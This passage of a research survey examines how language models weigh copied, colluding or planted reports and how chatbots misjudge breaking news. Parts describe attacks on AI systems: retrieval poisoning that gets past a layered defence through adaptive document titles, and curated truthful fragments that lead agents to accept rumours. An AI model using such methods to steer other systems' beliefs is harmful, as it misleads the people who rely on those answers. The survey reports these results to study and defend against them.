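| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three models in the table changed their answers decisively. Telling a model what kind of source lay behind a claim helped more than giving it a map of the citations. In a separate test of 30 weakly sourced claims, GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 as established when it had the map, but none when it had a label stating the kind of source. But models also follow wrong labels. When Jiao and colleagues used an unreliable model to write the labels, the models that received them presented 159 of 164 mislabelled claims as established.

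Labelling reports as copies can also make a model too suspicious. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims from a single unlabelled report, but only 1% when a table traced three copies to one wire story. If the model had counted the three copies as one report, its acceptance rate should have been close to 64%.

It therefore matters who wrote the record. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text, such as "according to police". Role-based provenance is the text's position in a conversation, such as the place reserved for a calculator's output. Authenticated provenance is an origin someone has established by means outside the text.

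Models respond to unproven claims about where an answer came from. All nine models in one of Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests accepted a wrong answer more often when the user said "my calculator showed" it than when the user said "I believe" it. The median difference was 18 percentage points, although the user offered no proof of having used a calculator. Anyone who can write the text can add such a claim and gain the extra trust. The caption that falsely cited the police after the Southport attack made this kind of claim.

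Authentication requires something a forger can't produce. A calculator program could attach a code computed from its output and a secret key, and software outside the model could check the code before passing the result on. A forger without the key would almost certainly fail the check. The same approach could show that a statement came from a police force's own system, but not whether it was true or how the officer who wrote it got the information.

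### Collusion without copying

Two sources can also agree in advance on what to say and then write their reports separately. Suppose a company pays two consultants to find that its factory is safe. Each visits the factory, takes measurements and writes an original report. Authenticated records would correctly show two authors, two visits and two sets of data. But both conclusions came from the company's instruction, which the records may not contain.

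Sources that have never been in contact can also have related errors. Bara's examples include separate datasets that sample the same population and separate sensors that pick up the same background noise. A provenance record can show that one report was derived from another, but it can't rule out other connections between them. Bara suggests that cryptography might one day let two journalists prove that they have different informants without naming either, but the informants could still have talked to each other.

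Shared mistakes can expose collusion if the sources collude often enough. Dong and colleagues ran simulations in which a group of colluding sources tried to outvote 25 ordinary ones. If the colluders copied all their other answers from one another, even 1,000 of them could not replace a single true answer. If they copied only half of their other answers, six were enough. Colluders with an accurate leader and a copying rate of 80% needed only four sources to plant one falsehood, but more than 700 to plant five. A group that lies together once may leave almost no sign of collusion in its answers. An AI system reading the web will rarely have the other evidence needed to detect it, such as the internal documents in the net neutrality case.

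## How language models respond to repeated claims

Even without collusion, a model that answers from search results has to decide how much weight to give each additional report. In experiments, people often count a repeated report more than once, even when they know how it was repeated. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, mostly with invented people and places. The model learned nothing about these in training, so any change in its answer should come from the reports.

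### Repetition against a more credible source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, pairs of tables about the same fictional person, organisation or place. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the versions. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. They used 7,440 pairs and showed each one in both orders.

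When each side had one table, the models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which a campaign can buy.

The researchers then gave the social media side extra support against a government agency in three different ways.

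| Support for the social media answer | Average shift from one table on each side |
|---|---|
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media answer, but in the third, the models kept favouring the government agency. The models responded far more to the repeated text than to the number of people it came from. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, though a second user might.

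Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repeated claims, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to keep its original answer when a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency's claim conflicted with a social media user's. However, the training examples only repeated a table from the same source, so they taught the model to ignore repetition without teaching it to tell copies from separate reports.

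The test is also artificial, because the models read tables instead of articles and had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. In a separate version of the one-against-one test, the researchers let the models say that the question couldn't be answered. Nine of the 13 models gave that option a probability of about 12% or less, although the question couldn't be answered from the tables alone.

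### Do models treat copies as confirmation?

Copying is common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled with an AI assistant's help, 52 shared a news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 carried other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages, but filtering out such text left the 18.9% almost unchanged.

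The researchers then showed four models claims about invented people, for example that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. One-sentence reports from invented outlets supported each claim, and the model had to answer true or false. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
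| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two. The individual percentages are therefore a poor guide to a model's judgment, and the differences between rows are more informative. A model that gave copies no weight would accept a claim as often after one report as after three copies of it.

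Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly fail this test. Phi4 changed its judgment on 55 of the 80 claims from false to true when given three copies of a report instead of one, and changed none from true to false. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Llama 3.2 seemed to respond mainly to the number of outlet names, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

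Both of these models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. This resembles the earlier examples in which a long run of unanimous witnesses is weaker evidence than a short one, but the experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned that way. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Leaving those out raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%, still far below the 90% for three copies.

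Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, as it had to the table that traced copies to one wire story. It accepted none of the claims, true or false.

The choice of answers explains much of this. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and answered "unsure" to the rest. With the note, it answered "unsure" to all of them rather than calling any false, so the note lowered acceptance by 11 points instead of 64. The extra option also showed that repeating a report made Gemini Pro more likely to accept the claim. Acceptance rose from 11% with one report to 59% with three copies, whereas the rise from 64% to 76% in the true-or-false version was not statistically significant.

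Notes about whether reports were independent affected Gemini Pro's answers only when they gave a reason for doubt. A false note saying that three identical copies were independent did not raise acceptance. But when the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Anyone able to attach such a label could therefore make the model less likely to accept a true story.

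When the researchers attributed the three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini Pro. They suggest that the models may have treated the same sentence from three rival organisations as suspicious.

Models were less likely to accept claims that contradicted what they already knew. With no reports, phi4 accepted 7% of lies about facts it knew, and three copies raised this to 24%. But it accepted genuine updates to known facts about as rarely, 5% of the time without reports and 20% with three copies. Prior knowledge partly protected phi4 against lies but also made it resist real changes.

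All four models are small or date from 2025, so current chatbots may behave differently.

### Removing copies before a model reads them

Because notes were unreliable, the researchers also tried grouping reports that appeared to be copies of one another and showing the model only the earliest in each group.

Their text-matching detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original. It linked none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. To catch rewrites, the researchers looked for new details:

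novelty = details in the later report that the earlier one lacks ÷ all details in the later report

The test scores a report by the share of its details (names, places, dates, amounts and quoted passages) that are new, and treats any report scoring below 0.4 as a copy. Suppose the first report names a mayor, a town and a sum of money. A rewrite with only those three details scores 0. A report that adds a witness and a second sum has two new details out of five, so it scores 0.4 and is not treated as a copy.

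The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled independent. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the test still caught 74%. It caught only 17% of 63 pairs of human-written articles based on the same source, because journalists who rewrite a wire story or press release usually add details. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", since both contain the same names.

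In a fuller test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of claims that the two smaller models accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, spread by copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
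| False, rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The gain is large, but the row for copies overstates it, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those articles in the first place. A simulation that assumed the detector caught 92% of copies reduced phi4's acceptance of copied lies only from 57% to 33%. With ten copies of each lie, the chance of missing at least one is

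1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

and a missed copy looks like a second source. In the same simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 75% to 65%, because one report was often enough to convince it.

After copies were removed, phi4's acceptance rate for true claims fell by about two percentage points. Llama 3.2's rate fell by ten points, a loss of nearly a third of the true claims it had accepted. Repetition had also led Llama 3.2 to accept many of those true claims.

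The method did not protect against collusion, because the two colluding sources had not copied each other and there were no copies to remove. A rule that accepted any claim found in two separate groups, without using the model, let through 99% of the colluding sources' lies.

The researchers also used the simulation to test learning from accepted claims. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stream of reports and then checked which claims it had learned. It learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim only once, a difference small enough to be chance. In this small test, whether a lie entered the training data mattered much more than how often it was repeated.

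### What a second report adds

Newer models can give much less weight to repetition when the text makes clear where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports. In one series, they first repeated a message, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally traced the second speaker's message to a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the models' choices.

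| Model | Repeating the message | Adding a second speaker | Adding a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |

Only the last step added evidence, and it had the largest effect in all 11 models with results for this test. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave some weight to repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol moved in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated claim, although hearing the same message twice is no reason to doubt it.

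These results are much more encouraging than those for Llama 3.2 and phi4, but differences in either the models or the scenarios could explain why. These scenarios traced each report to its original observation, which a page of search results rarely does.

How much weight a model gives independent evidence can also depend on what other information it has. In another test, Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence as well as its independence. Independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point on average, while track records changed them by 94 points. For GPT-5.4, independence changed choices by 70 points and track records by 11. A model that does well on one test of independence may therefore still fail to discount copies in other settings.

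Kawada and Kellis studied repetition in arithmetic, where a model already has some idea of the answer. They gave nine models one or two messages proposing an answer and measured how far the messages shifted the model's log-odds between that answer and the correct one. The effects of independent messages should add up on this scale, but the combined effect of two different messages fell short of the sum by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. If the two messages were equally persuasive alone, the second added only 29% to 61% as much as the first.

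This seems to happen because the models gave too little weight to what they believed before each message, although it looks like a sensible discount for dependence. By the second message, those earlier beliefs included the effect of the first. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones. A model that works this way would undervalue even a fully independent second report.

When the second message was identical to the first, the models largely ignored it, which is the right response to a copy. Schuster and colleagues found the opposite with repeated tables. The tasks differ in several ways, including whether the model could work out the answer itself, so neither result supports a general rule about repetition.

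### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A model may give copies too much weight because it doesn't detect their common origin, or because it detects the origin but doesn't account for it in its answer. To test these possibilities separately, Jiao and colleagues also asked the models in the citation test described earlier to identify and count the original pages. The table covers the 100 sets with one shared origin, all written in the same neutral style.

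| Model | Origin correctly identified | Claim presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 68 |

GPT-4.1 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 at finding the shared origin but still presented most of the claims as established. Failure to trace the links can't be the main problem for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually could not identify the origin, so it would need help with that first.

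In another set of 100 scenarios, the original page was visibly weak, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented 96 of those claims as established, GPT-4.1 presented 62, and Gemini 2.5 Flash presented 29. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models each presented five or fewer, while accepting at least 79% of matching claims that had independent primary records. Claude Haiku 4.5 presented only two, but it had presented 68 when the pages used neutral wording, so the drop must have come mostly from the admission of guesswork. A campaign's original page is unlikely to contain such an admission.

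Six models presented weakly sourced claims as established most often, and 79% of their answers that did so explicitly cited agreement between several sources as justification.

A correct judgment can also be lost when one step of an AI system passes its findings to the next. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the weak scenarios, it classified 97 of 100 as weak or circular. When they then had it write a summary and answer from that summary without the pages, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its classification to the summary reduced this to three. An agent that reports only a conclusion can therefore fail to pass on a warning it had already worked out.

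Models can likewise fail to use a source's track record, even when they can identify which source is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two disagreeing sources different track records, with seven of eight earlier reports correct for one and four of eight for the other, and then swapped the records. With everything else equal, a model should side with the better source each time. GPT-6 Sol did, and the swap moved its choices by the full 100 points. GPT-5.4 also identified the better source every time, but its choices moved by only six points. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not move.

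Changing the prompt helped some models. With the original text, swapping the track records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by one point. Restating the relevant facts raised this effect to 26 points. Organising those facts by source made little further difference, but adding a principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B continued to ignore track records, although the same principle raised the effect of separate origins on its choices from 36 to 58 points.

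Kawada and Kellis found an even sharper contrast using logic puzzles whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when given the same solutions as suggestions while solving the puzzles. Testing whether a model can recognise bad evidence when asked is thus a poor way to tell whether it will use that ability while solving a problem.

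### When models agree with one another

Asking several models for an answer may not catch one model's mistake, because models often share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The main measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so the result isn't just due to good models agreeing on the right answer. However, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which may explain part of the overlap.

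A model is especially likely to accept a wrong answer if it tends to make the same mistake itself. Kawada and Kellis had models solve each arithmetic problem 48 times and recorded the most common wrong answer. They then suggested that answer to the same model and compared how often it accepted it with how often it accepted other wrong answers about as far from the correct one. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own usual mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63% to 66% of the time.

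The models in this test already assigned the usual mistake a higher probability than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. A second model that makes the same mistake will therefore often push the first further towards it. The first model has no evidence that the second lacks, so their agreement reflects a weakness they share.

Agents that read the same material can agree on an unsupported claim that no source states. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), AI writers selected and arranged accurate fragments from Twitter to suggest a particular rumour. One feed about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack included a report that a police officer was at the scene when the attack began, followed by a report of his death. An agent inferred that he had been the first victim, though neither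 fact established this.

The researchers tested models on 1,090 rumours from six events. Five separate runs of the same model read each feed, wrote reports without knowing which rumour the researchers were testing, and then judged whether the feed supported it. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours overall. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote among the five runs, and also when another model reviewed the reports along with the original feed.

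Some of these rumours may have been true, so the figures measure unsupported belief, not false belief. The feeds were also designed to mislead. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full method of writing, arranging and revising the posts produced 77% acceptance, compared with 27% for a single AI writer with one prompt, so ordinary news feeds may cause such errors less often. Removing duplicate posts would not have prevented these errors, because the posts did not state the rumour.

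Hu and colleagues tested a separate program that searched for a post directly supporting the rumour and alerted the model if it found none. This improved decisions about which claims to accept by 6 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether names were hidden.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (*TriShieldRAG*, 2026) combined a filter for incoming documents, a trust ranking, and a vote between three models from different vendors. They tested the system on passages planted in a collection of 2.68 million. Against passages from an earlier attack, it reduced how often the planted answer won from 79% to 1%.

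The protection largely disappeared when an attacker adapted to it. Giving the planted documents a plausible title and removing the exact wording of the question got all 500 test documents past the first filter. The models then gave the planted answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the system had no defences. Even when only one of the five passages the models read was planted, the attack succeeded 13% of the time, and with two it succeeded 42% of the time.

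As planted passages filled more of the shared context, the three models agreed more. Agreement reached 0.96, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while the planted answer won nearly 99% of the time. Greater agreement went with lower accuracy in these tests, so it was a warning sign. This depends on how often the context contains planted material. If almost all searches returned sound pages, the models would usually be correct when they agreed.

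Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separate evidence matters more than separate vendors. They point to an earlier system, RobustRAG, which generates an answer from each passage alone and then combines the answers. This stops one planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others. Eight copies of a planted passage could still outvote two sound ones, so a system would also need to group copies first.

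### The missing test of timing and source age

None of these eight studies tested whether a model's belief changes when agreeing reports arrive suddenly, or when they come from new sites or accounts. This gap is serious because those features distinguish a burst of agreement from ordinary repetition.

A few experiments came close to testing how models respond when many reports appear at once. Zhang and colleagues changed the time of a reported event from 8am to noon, which moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by almost 100 points. However, a later event can change the earlier situation, which is different from many reports appearing at once. They also varied sources' track records, but not how long the sources had existed. Schuster and colleagues varied circulation and follower counts. Fang and colleagues' earlier study of invented publication dates showed that models ranked newer passages higher, but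 it did not test whether many new passages together made a claim more or less believable. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests that publication times could help identify copies that appear within hours of an original, but does not test this.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give a model ten reports with fixed wording and vary only the period the dates cover, from an hour to several years, and the ages of the sites that published them. The reports could use the earlier pair of claims, an explosion today and an old medical claim with no new evidence, because only the explosion would explain sudden agreement. If the model became equally suspicious of both claims, it would be reacting to suddenness alone. A model that reasoned well would become more cautious about the medical claim but still accept that the explosion had happened. The test should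 also allow "unsure" as an answer, because that option greatly changed Gemini Pro's results.

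## What suspicion costs when the news is real

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9am Eastern time, hours after the raid, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's confusion partly on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, and that reputable news organisations had already reported the story.

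### Why ChatGPT denied the capture

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the training text for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so automatic routing software decides which questions get a search, and the companies don't disclose how it works.

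Marcus found that ChatGPT gave the right answer a couple of hours after WIRED's test, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. If so, the correct answer on 5 January is weaker evidence of inconsistent routing. But whether the cause was a patch or inconsistent routing, the correct answer did not require new training text.

The case is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT treats sudden agreement as suspicious. It probably never fetched the reports, so it had no agreement to react to, and its remark about sensational headlines wasn't based on reading any. It took the event's absence from its training text as evidence that nothing had happened. This is Goldberg's "no news shortcut", which fails here. But a user can't tell from such an answer whether the chatbot has checked, and the Tow Center worries that people will believe someone has manipulated them.

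Perplexity's mistake comes closer to misplaced suspicion. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. If that is right, a filter meant to catch abuse prevented the search that would have settled the matter. The filter had flagged the question, though, rather than the news reports.

A question like WIRED's is also evidence that the event happened, because people are much more likely to ask why something happened if it did. Suppose a model without search starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that Maduro has been captured since its training ended. If people are 200 times as likely to ask the question when the capture is real, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. That is far too high for the model to flatly deny the capture when a search takes a few seconds.

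### Errors in both directions

A gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah in September 2025. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report, describes what chatbots said afterwards. A day after the killing, Perplexity's account on X said that Kirk had never been shot and was "still alive". Grok, the chatbot built into X, called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit". It also falsely said that CNN and the New York Times had identified the gunman as Michael Mallinson, a Utah Democrat. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, and thousands of posts accused him of the murder.

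Making Grok more suspicious of everything might have protected Mallinson, but it would not have helped with the video. The two claims differed in who could have known whether they were true. A large crowd saw the shooting, so readers should have expected videos of it, but nobody in that crowd could name the gunman, who was still at large.

Some people claimed that the video was AI-generated. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, said his team had analysed several videos of the shooting and found no sign of tampering, although he had also seen some AI-generated ones. After Maduro's capture, PolitiFact examined a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting him, which an X user said he had made with AI. Authentic photographs show Maduro with agents who were not in fatigues. Because people also make fakes of real events, an AI system that finds a fake picture in a burst should discard it, but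 has learned very little about whether the event happened.

The problem predates both cases. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a Pennsylvania rally in July 2024, Meta set its chatbot not to answer questions about the attack, to avoid repeating early confusion. After Meta lifted the block, the chatbot sometimes said that the shooting had not happened. Meta's software also put a warning label meant for a doctored photograph of Trump on the genuine one, because the two were nearly identical.

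Examples from long after an event are harder to find. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a chatbot that insisted in April that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, months after he took office, and admitted the mistake in May. One blogger's conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that denials can continue beyond the first hours. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports the opposite error, in which an AI presented false news as real. People share such cases because they are striking, so these examples don't show how often either error occurs.

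### How accurate are chatbots on the day's news?

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured this more systematically. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services and put each question to six chatbots with web search. In a separate four-day test, they gave four of the chatbots questions with a detail altered to create a false premise.

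| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | – | – |

The scores in the first column are impressive for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier, but the answer options helped. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

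Most errors came from searching. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 8% of errors, or about 1% of all answers (123 of 12,600), involved a chatbot overriding what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. So chatbots seldom rejected same-day news once they had found it. However, the questions assumed the events had happened and asked about details, which gave the chatbots little opportunity to deny the events.

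The questions with false premises show the opposite weakness. One was based on an article that described the nine people who died in an avalanche. The question was altered to ask who the six survivors were, and one option gave the article's description of the dead. The right answer was that there was not enough information. GPT-5 accepted such premises 64% of the time, whereas in January ChatGPT had rejected a true one. Telling a chatbot to doubt its users more would make it accept fewer false premises but reject more true ones.

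Claude noticed more false premises than Grok but answered fewer of the questions correctly, because it often failed to find the right information afterwards. The test was small, with 100 questions per chatbot, all in English. Its false premises were altered details of real events, so it doesn't show how readily the chatbots would believe in a made-up event.

### When true events look fake

A model that judges reports by how plausible they sound will make most of its mistakes on unusual events. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies of GPT-4o checking news videos, one by examining the content and the other by searching the web. One genuine video reported that a steel rod had impaled a man at a construction site. The first checker called this "highly improbable". The second found no reports of the accident and concluded that someone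 had invented it. Luo and colleagues point out that the accident may have happened somewhere with little coverage in English, or that local outlets may have described it in other words.

Such mistakes were common. By the paper's counts, the checker with web search labelled 95 of 238 genuine videos as fake in one collection and 101 of 200 in another. It caught 71% and 86% of the fakes, so its verdict of "fake" should multiply the odds that a video is fake by only about 1.8 in the first collection and 1.7 in the second. A small model trained to combine the two checkers' findings wrongly flagged far fewer genuine videos, 23% in the first collection and 11% in the second.

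Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble telling unlikely events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences about odd but possible events and about impossible ones, such as a stamp giving a car a parking ticket. In the hardest comparisons, every model rated the impossible sentence as more probable at least half the time. This is only indirect evidence about how models judge news, because assigning a probability to a sentence is not the same as judging whether it is true.

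Models can also distrust a whole type of journalism. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles without web search and asked whether they were real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 21% of the entertainment articles and 12% of the hard news fake, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 17.5% and 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors, so the errors are not inevitable. Rewriting entertainment stories in the style of hard news didn't reduce the errors much. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify, or gave reporting less credit because it was about entertainment. DeepSeek's judgments were also unstable. When Lai retested it on the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly called fake, it changed its verdict on 94.

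Newer models are not necessarily better at this. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four models 975 passages of financial news, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. A fifth of the passages were. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones, with a range from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. The genuine news was all more recent than the models' training text, and the models could not look anything up.

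The models had some ability to tell real passages from fabricated ones. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. When asked whether passages were fake without that hint, they were far too quick to suspect them. But when three of the models used a fabricated article to forecast share prices, and weren't asked whether it was fake, they questioned the event in their written reasoning only 6% of the time.

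Warning a model about manipulation can have a similar side effect. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught models persuasion tactics common in false claims, such as appeals to fear. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average believability rating for true claims then fell from 5.26 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, but its rating for false claims did not fall. The model had become more suspicious and worse at telling the two apart. Reminding it that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false reversed the effect. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder, so the side effect depends on the model.

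### How many alarms would be right?

As with detectors of fake news sites, most alarms will be false if manufactured bursts are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bursts are manufactured, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It raises

0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67

alarms, of which only 18 are right. An AI system that dismissed every flagged burst would be wrong almost three times out of four. The result depends heavily on how common manufactured bursts are.

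| Manufactured bursts per 1,000 | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| 100 | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 500 | 475 | 450 | 95% |

An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, in favour of manipulation. That is strong evidence, but it makes manipulation more likely than not only if more than about one burst in 19 is manufactured. Nearly half of Turkey's trending topics in the summer of 2019 were attacks, which is well above that threshold, while the share of manufactured earthquake reports is almost certainly below it. The same detector could therefore be very useful in one setting and harmful in another.

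A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. The next table applies the error rates from three of the studies above to 1,000 items, 20 of them fake. Those studies tested models on single articles, passages or videos, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the same models would perform on whole bursts.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
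| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, entertainment news | 51% | 17.5% | 182 | 6% |
| Four models, financial news | 98% | 46% | 467 | 4% |
| GPT-4o with search, first video collection | 71% | 40% | 405 | 4% |

An average false-alarm rate can also hide where the errors fall. Suppose that 30 of the 980 genuine bursts are about disasters or events without precedent. A detector that flagged 12 of those and 37 of the other 950 would still have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would wrongly flag 40% of the events that people most need to hear about.

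### Who bears the cost

People in danger have the most to lose when an AI system wrongly doubts real news. Someone in Caracas who asked ChatGPT on the morning of the raid whether it was safe to go out could have received dangerous advice. Denying the raid is worse than giving no answer, because a person who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere.

Suspicion also does more harm where few outlets report the news. In the BBC test, the chatbots' accuracy was 79% on Hindi questions, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote good Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article, especially for village-level incidents and local administration, and relied on English pages instead. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article put at 7% and English sources put at 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions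 from American servers, and the BBC's Hindi service covered more local topics, which may explain some of the gap.

A rule that required confirmation from several outlets would make this inequality worse. A flood in Mumbai would meet the requirement within minutes, but one in a rural district might never meet it, even if the one local reporter was accurate.

Protest movements are vulnerable for a different reason: detectors already misclassify legitimate groups as influence campaigns. An opponent could have crude fake accounts praise a movement so that a detector flags its genuine supporters too. Suspicion therefore gives manipulators a new method that takes very little effort and doesn't require anyone to believe a false claim.

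A single witness is sometimes right before anyone else, or right when an official account is misleading. After George Floyd died in May 2020, the Minneapolis police first described his death as a "medical incident" during a police interaction. Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, posted a video online that showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. An AI system that waited for the police to confirm her account would have given people the wrong one in the meantime. Less reputable outlets can also be first. Lai notes that the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

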